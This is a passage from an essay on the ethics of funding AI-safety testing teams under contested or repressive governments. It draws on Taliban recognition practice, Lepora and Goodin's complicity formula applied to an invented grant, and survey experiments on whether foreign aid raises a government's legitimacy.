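Afghanistan also shows how far a state can go in dealing with a government it refuses to recognise. International law usually treats whoever effectively controls a country, and is reasonably likely to keep control, as its government. Recognition is a separate step, which other states are free to withhold. Hayyar explains in *Does a Doorkeeper Stand Before the Law?* that a state can recognise a government by declaration or by conduct. There is no fixed list of acts that imply recognition. An act implies it only if it clearly shows that the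 state intends to recognise the government, as sending or accepting an ambassador usually does.

Technical contact alone does not meet that standard. In *The Non Recognition of the Taliban Government of Afghanistan* (Italy's Practice, 2022), the legal scholar Filomena Medea Tulli asked whether Italy had accidentally recognised the Taliban when its ministers called for dialogue with them. She concluded that it had not, because implied recognition requires a clear and unequivocal will and Italy had expressly ruled recognition out. The United States and several European countries, including Italy, held talks with the Taliban in Oslo in January 2022 and then declared that such meetings "in no way implied any sense of official recognition or legitimization".

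A denial does not always settle the matter, however. China accepted a Taliban-appointed ambassador in late 2023 and sent its own to Kabul, but insisted that it did not intend this as recognition, which Hayyar finds hard to believe. Russia formally recognised the Taliban in July 2025, and was still the only state to have done so when VOA's *US cautions nations against supporting Taliban as Moscow hosts Afghanistan meeting* appeared in October 2026.

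The legal question of recognition does not arise for most AI grants, because only states can recognise a government and they already recognise most contested ones, presumably including the one in the invented case. Jailing opposition leaders does not change that. The question would matter to a public evaluation body that wanted to work with officials under an unrecognised government. Its lawyers could probably let it share test methods with them, provided its own government said plainly that it did not intend recognition.

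But legal recognition depends on what the outside state meant, while perceived legitimacy depends on what other people conclude, and they may never see the disclaimer. The Oslo statement could settle whether the meeting counted as recognition, but not what Afghans thought when they saw Taliban envoys received in a European capital.

### How the Taliban present technical contact

On 23 June 2026, EU officials met a Taliban delegation in Brussels for the first time, to discuss sending failed asylum seekers back to Afghanistan. According to The Straits Times' *EU hosts Taliban officials in Brussels for first time*, the European Commission called it a technical-level meeting with "de facto authorities". Belgium gave the visitors one-day visas that did not allow travel to the rest of the Schengen area. The Taliban's foreign ministry said the agenda also included a possible consular presence in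 the EU and trust-building measures. Hannah Neumann, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected that "every official meeting sends a political signal" and that the Taliban wanted legitimacy, not technical discussions.

The Loop's *How the EU normalises the Taliban without recognising it* recounts that Commission officials went to Kabul in January, a formal invitation followed in May, and by June the EU could describe the Brussels meeting as a follow-up. Each contact made the next one look routine. The Taliban add to this effect by often publishing photographs of visiting envoys, as Khaleej Times' *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban builds diplomacy despite lack of recognition* (2026) reports. In the 1990s, they let the UN's humanitarian coordinator stay even after they stopped cooperating with its political mission, and Suhrke and Schmeidl suggest that the leadership may have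 hoped the aid agencies' presence would confer some legitimacy.

Opponents of engagement fear that it also wastes leverage. The George W. Bush Institute's *The Role of Foreign Enablers in Perpetuating Taliban Corruption in Afghanistan* argues that growing contact weakens two of the best incentives outsiders have, diplomatic recognition and a place in the world economy, even if no state formally recognises the Taliban. LCTS's *The Taliban's Foreign Policy* agrees that the promise of recognition has lost force as the Taliban have gained ambassadors and trade without it. But that promise had not achieved much for women before then. In Oslo the Taliban assured donors that they were willing to reopen girls' secondary schools, then went back on their word later that year.

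All this is good evidence that the Taliban want contact to look like acceptance, but much weaker evidence that anyone has been persuaded. Foreign governments have become more willing to deal with them, but time alone might explain that. Erica Gaston, who worked on a UN review of Afghan policy, told AFP that more and more countries accept Taliban rule as a reality, whether or not they like it.

The minister in the invented case could use the foundation's name in the same way, even if the agreement said that the grant implies no approval.

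### Dangerous models cross borders

The EU invited the Taliban to Brussels because it wanted to deport people and needed Kabul's cooperation, not out of concern for the Afghan civil service. The case for funding AI tests under a contested government can rest on the same kind of self-interest.

People almost anywhere can use an AI model over the internet, or run their own copy if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A pathogen grown with a model's help would also spread across borders. People in other countries therefore gain when any government can tell which models are dangerous, including a government they dislike. This argument does not depend on the engineers being independent of their ministers. The ministers may benefit too, as long as the gain in safety for people elsewhere is larger.

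International Crisis Group made much the same argument in 2021, warning that if the Afghan state collapsed, more migrants, drugs and possibly terrorists would go abroad. Some continuing contact with the Taliban follows the same logic. Khaama Press' *UN to Hold Afghanistan Envoys Meeting in Doha on December 6–7* (2026) notes that Taliban authorities take part in a UN-backed working group on narcotics, although the UN still presses them over women's rights.

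The Taliban learned to use these fears. In October 2021 their foreign minister told Europeans that he did not want them burdened with Afghan migrants, and urged donors to invest in Afghanistan so that people would stay. International Crisis Group also noted that the Taliban had a motive to talk up the terrorist threat. A technology ministry could likewise describe its country as the weak link in global AI safety whenever a grant came up for renewal.

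A more basic difficulty is that a test protects nobody until the result reaches someone who can act on it. If the engineers find that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen and tell the developer, the developer can fix it for users everywhere, but if they tell only the minister, people abroad are no safer and the security service has learned of a capability it could use. Even an honest warning does less when the model's weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies, though other governments could still use the warning to prepare.

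Not every extra team would add much. If testers in London have already examined a model, foreigners gain little beyond a check on the first result when eight engineers elsewhere repeat the work. They gain most when the local team can test something that foreign testers cannot, such as an unreleased model from a domestic company or misuse in a language that few of them speak. The foundation could ask the ministry which models it plans to test. If they were all well-known American products, the grant would do little for anyone abroad. It would do far more if they were the country's own unreleased models and the ministry agreed to share the findings.

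## The case for weighing each grant: degrees of complicity

A foundation that asks which models the ministry plans to test has already begun to judge the grant by its details. People who hold the third view do this on principle. They accept that paying for the engineers could help the ministers do wrong, but they think it matters how much the grant would help.

*On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013) gives a detailed account of this view. Chiara Lepora is a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin is a philosopher. According to Hugo Slim's review, the book grew out of a question that a young soldier asked Lepora after a medical talk in a poor country at war. He asked whether he should use condoms when he took part in rape, and she said yes. Her answer might spare a woman an infection, but Lepora wondered whether it also made her complicit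 in whatever he did next.

### How the formula works

Lepora and Goodin distinguish being complicit in a wrong from carrying it out. People who carry it out together are co-principals, which is worse than being complicit. Someone whose conduct could not have affected the wrong is not complicit in it, though she may have behaved badly in other ways. In a précis of their book, they suggest that pardoning a crime that is wholly in the past may be an example of such conduct.

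The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* applies the distinction to technology. A researcher who improves a facial recognition algorithm contributes to the harm others later do with it, and may or may not deserve blame. Consultants who adapt and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are co-principals. A foundation that pays for general AI testing is closer to the researcher. If it paid the engineers who do that testing to adapt their tools to read dissidents' messages, it would be in the consultants' position.

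The book makes blame for an act of complicity a function of four things: the "badness of principal wrongdoing", the helper's "responsibility for contributory act", the "extent of contribution" and the "extent of shared purpose with principal wrongdoer". The summary gives the equation, in which CB stands for the helper's blameworthiness:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the wrong itself is. It leaves aside how wicked the wrongdoer is as a person.
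- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew that the thing she contributed to was wrong. If any of these is missing altogether, RF is zero. Knowledge includes whatever she could and should have found out.
- CF, the contribution factor, depends on how central the help was, how close it stood to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether anyone can undo it, and when it came. It also depends on the helper's part in the planning and how readily she went along with the wrongdoer's plan.
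- SP, shared purpose, is how far the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them and how much they guide what she does.

RF multiplies both halves of the formula, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has an RF of zero and bears no blame, however much he helped. A donor who detests everything the government stands for scores zero on shared purpose but can still be to blame under the first half of the formula. The formula also separates how bad an act is from how much the person who did it is to blame. In one of the book's cases, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Shooting her is a worse act than making the threat, but Jim acts under duress, so Sam is more to blame.

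If the equation is taken literally, somebody who shares the wrongdoer's purpose but contributes nothing would also be blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin do not count that person as complicit, so the equation applies only where there is a contribution, or at least the chance of one.

The framework doesn't measure the good an act does. It yields what philosophers call *pro tanto* blame, meaning blame before anyone has weighed the considerations on the other side. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply the framework to a fertility doctor whose clinic pushes expensive extra treatments with little evidence behind them. The doctor knows about the marketing, works there by choice, and supplies something essential to the clinic, so she has a moral case to answer. Whether she is to blame overall depends on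 her response. She could challenge the practice, reduce her own part in it, or at least declare her role and justify it while raising her concerns. A foundation could do much the same by publishing its reasons for the grant.

### Aid in the camps for Rwandan refugees

The book tests the framework at greatest length on the refugee camps that grew up around Rwanda's borders after the 1994 genocide. More than two million people had fled, including soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the killing. The army's leaders took charge of the camps. They diverted aid, trained recruits, killed opponents, and used the civilians to shield themselves from punishment. Aid agencies could work through these leaders or abandon the refugees.

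Lepora and Goodin assess the agencies' part in the use of refugees as a human shield. They find that the agencies neither committed this wrong nor adopted the army's plan, but were complicit because they knew, or could and should have known, that the army would siphon off supplies and grow stronger. The milder charge of merely looking away might fit individual staff, such as the water specialist who told an interviewer, "I bring the equipment, I show them how to use it and I'm done".

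How complicit each agency was depended on what it did. The agencies contributed most seriously by setting up the camps without separating fighters from civilians, because the army could not otherwise have hidden behind the refugees. The UN refugee agency later hired 300 people to improve security but let the camp leadership choose them. Militia leaders also drew up the lists of who should receive food. The food and water supplied during the cholera epidemic of July 1994 mattered less to the army. These supplies were "potentially essential" to the abuse only if the militias diverted them for war and might, in some circumstances, have failed without them.

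Lepora and Goodin conclude that medical and logistical help at the height of the epidemic was justified, even though it was complicit. They say agencies should refuse to help when the harm would outweigh the good. They offer no general threshold, so readers must weigh the harm and good again to decide whether the agencies should have stayed for the full two years.

The damaging decisions were mostly about who controlled the aid. The matching questions for a testing team are who hires the engineers, who chooses what they test and who sees the results first. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Without aid, the refugees would have died within days, whereas AI tests guard against harms that may never happen, so a donor to a testing team has much less good to weigh against its complicity. The wrong it risks contributing to is usually smaller too.

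### Whether donors share the blame for harm they foresee

Lepora and Goodin think an agency can be right to help and still bear some blame. Jennifer Rubenstein took a similar position in her 2015 book *Between Samaritans and States*. As Rowe explains in *Providing Aid and Foreseeing Harm*, Rubenstein describes aid workers' hands as "spattered" with blood that other people shed. The aid workers bear part of the responsibility for harm they could predict, even if they meant well and did more good than harm. Rubenstein does not think they should stop helping just to keep their hands clean when the benefits outweigh the harm.

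The philosopher Tom Rowe disagrees about the blame. He argues that rescuers are blameless if they save 100 people knowing that their aid will allow a villain to kill 20 others. He starts from a case with no villain, in which a rescuer brings medicine to 100 dying people on an island but carries a virus that is harmless to them and will kill 20 healthy people on an island nearby. Rowe thinks the rescuer may go ahead, since he saves far more people and does not intend the deaths. In Rowe's view, the rescuer may owe an apology but is not to blame.

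In the next case, a bridge replaces the virus. The 100 people can escape over it, but a killer will use it to reach the 20. Rowe argues that these rescuers can't be more to blame than the man with the virus, because someone else does the killing, for his own reasons. The original aid case has the same structure as the bridge case, so he concludes that the aid workers are not to blame either.

Both writers would give the aid and disagree only about what the rescuers must answer for afterwards. But Rowe's cases allow just two options. Suppose the rescuers could have fitted the bridge with a gate that kept the killer out, at little extra cost, and did not. The killer still acts on his own plan, yet it is hard to call the rescuers blameless. On Rowe's own account, people are blameworthy when an action reveals something about their attitude to others that damages their relations with them, and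 leaving out the gate reveals indifference to the 20. A foundation can usually change what its grant pays for, so even on Rowe's view it could be to blame for choosing a careless design.

### Different kinds of dilemma

Lidén and Roepstorff (2023), in *Mopping Up, Keeping Down, and Propping Up*, sort the problems of aid agencies under authoritarian rule into three types. An agency may mop up humanitarian problems the regime caused. It may help keep down minorities or the opposition by distributing aid as the authorities dictate. Or it may prop up the regime by aligning with its wider political interests, which makes political change less likely.

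All three could arise in AI testing. A foundation would be mopping up if it paid to find the flaws in a model that a state-owned company had rushed out. It would be helping to keep people down if the ministry insisted that a test for dangerous content count criticism of the president as a danger. Propping up is the most likely, because the ministry need only use the team to look like a responsible technological power.

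Lidén and Roepstorff show that people who start from different ethical views can reach different conclusions in the same setting. A professional guided by duties may disagree with one guided by outcomes. A pluralist, who thinks states with different values must live alongside each other, may disagree with a solidarist, who puts people's rights ahead of their rulers' sovereignty. These differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts of a grant.

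In *The Donor's Dilemma*, Dasandi and Erez (2015) distinguish three kinds of dilemma by what the donor itself does. In a complicity dilemma, somebody else does wrong while the donor pursues a good aim. In a double effect dilemma, the donor's own action causes harm as a side effect. In a dirty hands dilemma, which Dasandi and Erez regard as rare, the donor does wrong as a means to the good result. Funding the engineers would normally raise a complicity dilemma. Agreeing to hide a dangerous finding from the public to keep the ministry's cooperation would be a case of dirty hands for the foundation.

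Dasandi and Erez also define complicity more broadly than Lepora and Goodin do. They argue that a donor can be complicit by condoning a wrong, even without causally contributing to it. Under their definition, a foundation that stopped mentioning the jailed politicians would be complicit even if its silence changed nothing. Under Lepora and Goodin's definition, it would be complicit only if its silence might have encouraged further arrests.

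Some critics think that attention to complicity can become self-regard. *Moral narcissism and moral complicity in global health and humanitarian aid*, a commentary in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, discusses this criticism using Médecins Sans Frontières' work in Myanmar, in Libya and on the Syria-Jordan border. Moral narcissism begins when proper concern for one's own integrity "turns into moral self-indulgence". A foundation that refused to make the grant mainly because it disliked seeing its name beside the minister's would fit this description.

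The charge of vanity does not show that refusing is wrong, since a donor with vain motives can still be right about the harm. Vanity can also encourage funding, because staff who see themselves as preventing catastrophes may be slow to notice that they are training someone's hackers.

### Three designs for one grant

In an invented example, the ministry asks for $5 million for its testing team, and the foundation considers three kinds of grant. It could give unrestricted cash, pay in instalments for a suite of biosecurity tests only, or pay the team to write testing software and publish it free for anyone to use. The wrong at issue is the government's persecution of its opponents. Every score runs from 0 to 1.

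The foundation's responsibility is 1, because nobody is forcing it to give, it has publicly condemned the arrests, and it can find out how ministries use such money. The badness of the persecution is 0.8, and shared purpose is 0. These scores describe the donor and the government, so they are the same for each design, and the designs differ in blame only because their contributions differ.

Cash gets 0.3 for contribution. The ministry could pass it to the police and the foundation could not get it back, but a government can usually find $5 million elsewhere. The biosecurity tests get 0.1 because they are of little use against dissidents and the foundation can stop the instalments. The open tools get 0.2. A security service could adapt them and nobody can recall published software, but the service could probably find similar tools elsewhere.

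The last two columns go beyond the formula. They show a guess at the good each design would do and the result of subtracting the blame from that guess. The subtraction assumes that good and blame can be measured in the same unit.

| Design | RF | BF | CF | SP | Blame | Good done | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted cash | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Ring-fenced biosecurity tests | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
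| Open-source tools | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

On these scores the biosecurity tests win narrowly and cash fails. Four changes show how much depends on the inputs:

- If the ministry would have paid for the biosecurity tests anyway, the grant frees $5 million of its own money and the ring-fence achieves nothing. The biosecurity row then becomes the same as the cash row.
- If the open tools include a kit for breaking into computers that the security service could not otherwise get, their contribution might rise to 0.5. Their blame becomes 0.40, the highest of the three, and their balance falls to 0.10. A toolkit that only marks multiple-choice answers would score far lower on contribution, even under the same open licence.
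- If the government merely harasses newspapers and the badness is 0.3, the open tools come first with 0.44, the biosecurity tests score 0.42 and even cash rises to 0.11.
- If the foundation comes to want these ministers to stay in power, perhaps because they support its favoured AI treaty, shared purpose might be 0.3. That takes 0.3 off every balance. The order stays the same, but the two better designs barely stay above zero.

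Cash ranks last, or ties for last, in all of these versions. That result is more robust than the ranking of the other two designs. A fuller calculation would also count the other governments that might misuse the open tools, and there could be many of them.

### Guessed numbers and lenient scorers

An obvious objection is that the numbers are guesses. Lowering the open tools' contribution from 0.2 to 0.15 is enough to put them ahead of the biosecurity tests, and no evidence could show a foundation which figure is right. The formula also adds shared purpose to contribution, so somebody must decide how much shared purpose equals a given amount of contribution to a given wrong. The donor usually does the scoring, and a programme officer who has spent a year preparing the grant can find reasons to choose 0.1 over 0.3.

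Lepora and Goodin's best answer rests on what they claim for the formula and how they define its terms. The publisher's description of their book calls the formula a "decision heuristic", which is a much more modest claim than measurement. The definitions also rule out some easy excuses. A donor cannot lower its responsibility by failing to ask where the money goes, because the test covers what it could and should have known. Good intentions reduce the shared-purpose term to zero but do not change the other half of the equation.

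Lepora and Goodin also set a low threshold for complicity. Slim, who finds their framework "a bit clunky" but useful, says the pair want organisations to recognise that they have "a case to answer" before denial sets in and they become committed to a damaging course. Lepora and Goodin want people to keep calling complicity an evil even when it is the lesser evil.

The formula handles excuses about ignorance and motive better than it handles optimism. A donor can admit that its grant needs justifying and still overestimate the good it will do, and the formula would not catch the mistake. The foundation could ask someone who opposes the grant to fill in the contribution and benefit columns, then check whether the ranking changes. It could also drop the numbers, as Stanbury and colleagues did, and answer the underlying questions in words, which would make the exercise look less precise but keep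 most of its usefulness.

Slim also expects the complaint that the approach is too liberal or gives too much weight to consequences, and he notes that many people would want a more absolute line on particular regimes. A balance of 0.37 will not persuade someone who believes that nobody should fund a government that jails its opponents, because on that view no amount of good could offset the blame.

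## Does outside funding raise a government's standing with its citizens?

Survey data wouldn't change the decision of a donor who would never fund a government that jails its opponents. Most other objections to the grant include a prediction that citizens will think better of the ministers if a respected foreign donor pays for some of the ministry's work. Researchers have tested similar predictions about clinics, roads and schools. They usually tell randomly chosen survey respondents that foreigners pay for a service, then compare those respondents' opinions of their own government with the other respondents' opinions.

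### Why a null result matters to both sides

Most of this research began from the fear that aid makes citizens think less of their state. *China and the African State* (Blair and Roessler 2016) describes how that might happen. People pay taxes partly because they expect services in return. If foreigners build the roads and hospitals, people may decide that their government is useless and stop paying. The government would then have less money for services, which would give people more reason to think it useless.

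If outside funding raises confidence in a contested government, an aid agency that wants a weak state to earn its citizens' trust would welcome the result, but someone who wants the foundation to refuse the ministry would see it as evidence that foreign money props up rulers.

A null result, meaning no detectable difference, weakens the case for refusing a grant, although the grant could still give ministers skills or spare money without making them more popular. It also means supporters can't argue that the grant will lead citizens to trust their public institutions more. Blair and Roessler accept that, given their own null results, both fears and hopes about aid's effect on legitimacy may be overblown.

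### An HIV programme in India and clinics in Bangladesh

In *Foreign Aid and Government Legitimacy* (2015), Dietrich and Winters describe an experiment in which they told a sample of Indians about an HIV/AIDS programme, but told only some of them that the money came from abroad. Knowing about the foreign funding made no detectable difference to how people rated Indian officials and institutions, and it did not reliably improve their opinions of the donor, the United States.

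A larger experiment in Bangladesh did find an effect. Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters (2015), in *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy*, surveyed 2,294 adults across the country in September 2014. Everyone watched a one-minute video about the Smiling Sun Clinics, a non-profit network for poor communities that USAID, then the American government's aid agency, had helped fund since 1997. The control group saw the clinics' logo, while the other group saw USAID's logo and the words "From the American People" in Bangla. Interviewers then told the USAID group that the United States had given the clinics more than 4.5 billion taka, about $57 million, and asked whether Bangladesh should take the money.

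The table gives each group's average answers. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect.

| Question | Scale | Control group | Told of US funding | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in national government | 1–3 | 2.36 | 2.38 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Confidence in local government | 1–3 | 2.18 | 2.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Confidence in seven political and state institutions | 0–14 | 8.37 | 8.62 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
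| Tax department has the right to make people pay | 1–5 | 4.08 | 4.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Those who govern are engaged in rampant corruption | 1–5 | 3.61 | 3.50 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

*Some differences do not match the averages exactly because of rounding.*

Local government gained 0.07 on a three-step confidence scale, equivalent to seven people in every hundred moving up one step, for example from partial to full confidence, and nobody moving down. The national government gained almost nothing, which would suit people who want to help public services without helping the ministers above them. But those who heard about the American money were also slightly less likely to call the country's rulers corrupt, so national politicians may have gained something too.

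The gap between local and national government may also be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true effect on the national government could be anywhere from a loss of 0.05 to a gain of 0.07. A common correction for testing five outcomes at once requires a p-value below 0.01, and no result in the table meets that threshold.

The effects were larger in some groups. Confidence in local government rose by 0.26 among people who had used the clinics, compared with 0.03 among everyone else. It rose by 0.22 among people who called themselves politically active and by 0.16 among those who had finished secondary school. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that these people know foreign money is hard to get and credit local leaders for getting it. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it directly.

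### Who gets the credit

Because both groups in Bangladesh saw the clinics, the experiment measured the effect of learning who paid for them. That comparison suits the claim that a donor's name serves as an endorsement of the rulers. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a minister takes credit for a service and never mentions the donor.

Dietrich and colleagues describe a field experiment by Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak that comes closer to that situation. In rural Bangladesh, subsidies for building sanitation facilities at first raised support for the local government. Support returned to its original level after people learned that a charity had provided the subsidies and that the local government had played no part in obtaining them.

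Telling people about the donor therefore removed credit from the government in one experiment and added it in the other. The most likely reason is that the villagers learned their government had done nothing, whereas people who watched the clinic video could assume theirs had helped. Publishing who paid for the AI testing team might stop the minister from claiming too much credit. It would not remove all the credit, because the ministry asked for the grant and would run the team.

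Credit also seems to depend on what people thought of the government beforehand. In *Aiding the virtuous circle?*, Winters, Dietrich and Mahmud (2018) conclude from an experiment in a nationwide survey in Bangladesh that foreign aid signals a government's competence to its citizens. The effects were particularly large among the majority who saw a lot of corruption in the country. This is awkward for anyone who wants to fund a contested government, because it suggests that a government with a bad reputation has more to gain from foreign help.

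The same three researchers ran the clinic experiment, and the two papers may share respondents, so they should not count as independent evidence. Seeing a government as corrupt is also different from rejecting its right to rule. A well-run clinic may pleasantly surprise someone who expects officials to steal, but it may do less to win over someone whose party leader is in jail.

### Taxes and opposition voters in Liberia

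Blair and Roessler studied Liberia, by far the most aid-dependent country on 2010 figures. Their main measure of whether people saw the state as legitimate was whether they felt they ought to pay taxes. They interviewed about 190 people in the city of Gbarnga and about 700 in rural towns and villages.

Interviewers read some respondents a short text about public services. One version credited the Liberian government, another China and another the United States. The foreign versions said that the donor paid for roads, schools and hospitals with its own money and could do so even if Liberians paid no tax. A control group heard no text. The interviewers then asked whether Liberians should pay taxes even if they are poor, even if the government makes bad policies, even if it is corrupt, and even if foreigners provide most services anyway, with one point for each yes.

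The Chinese text had no detectable effect. In one of the two samples, the American text seemed to strengthen the sense of duty, compared with both the Chinese text and no text. In the other, none of the texts made a detectable difference.

What people say about taxes may differ from what they do, so Blair and Roessler (2021) also ran a game with real money, reported in *Foreign Aid and State Legitimacy*. In Gbarnga, 722 people played ten rounds. In each round, players received an envelope containing up to 200 Liberian dollars, then worth a little over two US dollars, reported how much was in it, and paid a quarter of the amount they reported. One player in ten faced an audit, with a fine for hiding income. Players in every group hid at least half their income on average, and the texts made no difference.

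The wording of the texts and the size of the samples limit what these null results can show. Each text praised the provider and then warned that it might waste money, mistreat workers or let officials steal, so the praise and the warning could have cancelled each other out. The samples were also too small to distinguish a tiny effect from none. Blair and Roessler calculate that detecting a difference as small as the one they saw between the Chinese text and no text would have required more than 3,000 rural respondents. In the tax game, it would have required about 32,000 players, more than half the population of Gbarnga. They take this as a sign that any effect is very small, although statisticians disagree about the value of such calculations when they are made after a study.

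Willingness to pay tax is also a poor measure of what people think of their rulers. In Gbarnga, 83 per cent of respondents thought the government was corrupt, yet 84 per cent said people should pay taxes even to a corrupt government. They seem to have separated their duty to the state from their opinion of the people running it. The Liberian evidence therefore bears more on attachment to the state than on ministers' popularity.

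However, rural Liberians who had voted for the opposition in 2011 felt less obliged to pay taxes after hearing about American services. Blair and Roessler suggest that these voters thought the president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, was too close to the United States, but they urge caution about the result because they had not planned the comparison in advance. If the pattern is real, foreign support could please some citizens and anger the government's opponents, and an average for the whole country would hide both reactions. This possibility matters a great deal in the invented case, where the opposition's leaders are in jail.

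### Living near a real project

Experiments with videos and short texts show how people react to a few minutes of information. Blair and Roessler also used Afrobarometer, a long-running series of opinion surveys, to study people living near actual projects in six African countries.

Donors do not choose sites at random, and may choose places where people already trust the government more. To allow for this, the researchers compared people living within 30 kilometres of a finished project with people near one that was only planned. People near finished Chinese projects scored 0.23 points higher on a five-point index of trust in government than similar people near no project, and those near planned Chinese projects scored 0.05 points higher. The difference of 0.18 points is the estimated effect of the project, about a tenth of the usual spread in people's answers.

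The estimate for American projects was smaller, at 0.11, and could easily be due to chance. The Chinese estimate fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who lived near both finished and planned projects. Across 38 countries, the effect of Chinese projects on trust was only about 0.05, also not significant, though citizens' belief that their democracy was of high quality rose slightly in that larger sample.

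Any gain may also fade. Dietrich and colleagues summarise research in north-eastern Afghanistan between 2007 and 2009 that found more support for district and provincial government in places with more small foreign-funded building projects, but the effect did not last through the study.

### Projects that bypass the state

Some researchers find that aid damages the state's standing. In *Bad signals?*, Belmonte, Bove and Di Salvatore (2025) argue that earlier work missed the damage because it grouped different kinds of project together. They matched Afrobarometer interviews in 30 countries to World Bank projects that had recently started nearby, and sorted the projects by whether they provided public goods, such as schools, and whether the state took part.

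Public goods provided without the state lowered people's willingness to pay taxes by about 35 per cent of a standard deviation, a much larger effect than the opposite one Blair and Roessler found. Belmonte and colleagues found an effect of about the same size when they compared people interviewed in the days just before and just after a project began. Confidence in state institutions also fell. When the state helped provide the public goods, willingness to pay taxes did not change.

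A third kind of project in the same study builds up the state's own institutions, for example by training civil servants, and is the closest match to the AI testers. These projects had no detectable effect on willingness to pay taxes, possibly because citizens rarely notice them. This finding is probably the best available evidence on how ordinary people would react to eight engineers in a technology ministry.

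The study is also relevant to bypass funding, which opponents of the grant often prefer. The damage was greatest among people who lived in well-served areas and saw little corruption, presumably because they expected more of the state. A donor who wants the present rulers to lose support might not mind this damage, but a loss of confidence in state institutions could outlast those rulers and make it harder for a better government to govern. A university team testing chatbots would be far too obscure to do much of this harm, though a large and visible programme might.

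*A matter of trust* (2024) reports that, in survey experiments, people in Indonesia and Myanmar were less supportive of aid when the donor controlled it instead of their government, while people in Nepal were more supportive. People's reactions depended more on how much they trusted their own government than on how much they trusted the donor.

### Technical assistance and political change

A government could become more secure without becoming more popular, for instance by using aid money to pay off its supporters. *Did Aid Promote Democracy in Africa?* (Gibson, Hoffman and Jablonski, 2015) examined this possibility in the political openings across sub-Saharan Africa after 1989. It separated technical assistance, meaning expertise and training, from other aid.

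Political liberalisation became more likely when technical assistance rose as a share of a country's economy. Other forms of aid had no such effect, and in some versions of the analysis they were associated with higher spending on patronage, the jobs and favours rulers give in return for loyalty.

Gibson and colleagues argue that technical assistance brings closer monitoring. A ruler can easily move cash to wherever it buys the most loyalty, but that is harder when donors are watching how the government spends money. With less patronage to offer, rulers had to make political concessions, such as holding elections. In earlier periods, when donors watched less closely, aid had mostly given rulers more to hand out. The researchers conclude that aid has both entrenched dictators and helped to remove them.

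Paying for specialist engineers looks more like technical assistance than like cash, but it doesn't give the foundation the monitoring on which the argument depends. Experts who help a finance ministry with its accounts can see where the money goes, whereas engineers who test whether a model can break into a power grid learn nothing about the government's spending. A grant that included an independent audit of the ministry's accounts would be closer to the kind of help Gibson and colleagues have in mind, though one small audit would do little to restrain a ruler's patronage.

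The historical evidence has limits too. Donors may have sent more experts to countries that were already opening up, in which case political change would have attracted the assistance rather than resulted from it. The study covers a period when many African governments faced pressure both at home and abroad. Cheeseman and Desrosiers point out that a contested government today may have other donors to turn to.

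### After the aid cuts of 2025

The United States' abrupt cuts to foreign aid provided a different kind of test. Aid from the mostly rich countries of the OECD fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the fastest fall on record, according to MacDonald (2026). If foreign money had been keeping citizens content with their governments, losing it suddenly might cause trouble.

*Aid shocks and political conflict* (Graham, 2026) compared places by the location of their aid projects and found that the disruption to aid caused a substantial increase in conflict, including riots, which civilians usually drive, and battles between armed groups. *Aiding peace or conflict?* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) also found that the abrupt end of American aid led to more violence in Africa.

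These results fit the view that aid helps governments avoid some unrest, but they do not show that it improved anyone's opinion of their government. Hungry people may riot whatever they think of the president. Cutting off help that people depend on is also very different from declining to start a new programme, and the loss of eight engineering posts would not cause mass protests.

MacDonald studied opinion more directly in Kenya. At the height of the aid cuts, support for hosting refugees fell in the regions that host them, relative to the rest of the country. She argues that the jobs and services aid brought had helped local people accept the burdens of hosting. People seem to have changed their minds about the policy when they lost visible benefits, but support for a refugee policy is different from support for the government.

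### From clinics to AI tests

People often do not notice who funds aid, even when the donor's branding is visible. In the Bangladesh experiment, 24 per cent of people who had just watched a video with USAID's logo could name the United States as the clinics' main funder, compared with 11 per cent in the control group. Most of the rest said they did not know. A foundation's name in a ministry's annual report would reach far fewer people.

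If 2% of citizens heard about the AI testing team and reacted as strongly as politically active Bangladeshis did to news of American money for clinics, average confidence would rise by 0.0044 on the three-step scale. That is equivalent to fewer than one citizen in 200 moving up one step. Even this estimate is probably too high, because the clinics, unlike the testing team, had patients who liked them.

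The effect might also reverse depending on what the money funds. Dietrich and colleagues caution that people may judge foreign funding differently in the security sector, where they see keeping order as the state's own job. Testing whether a model can attack a power grid is closer to security than to maternity care. Some citizens might think less of a government that needed foreigners to pay for such tests, especially if an opposition newspaper suggested that the donor would see the results.

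Public opinion could matter more if the minister publicised the grant heavily. All the informational experiments described here exposed people to a message only once, so they can't show what a year of speeches and television coverage would do. To use the team this way, the minister would need a story that ordinary people cared about, such as a thwarted attack on a hospital.

Officials, AI companies and other governments are more likely than ordinary citizens to notice the team, and experiments on citizens cannot show how they would respond. The closest evidence comes from *Elite attitudes toward aid in Tunisia*, which asked 1,900 local politicians about development projects that differed in several ways, including who paid. The politicians strongly disliked projects funded by USAID, and their answers suggested that the reason was more ideological than financial. Officials like these may avoid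 a project because of which foreign donor funds it.

The Tunisian politicians were reacting to the American government, which many people in the region distrust for reasons unrelated to aid. A private foundation might be received better, and specialists in a technology ministry may care more about a funder's technical reputation than its nationality. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by describing the team to a few hundred officials and AI company staff, naming the foreign funder to only half of them, and asking everyone how much they would trust the team's findings.

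## Can an evaluation body stay separate from the government that runs it?

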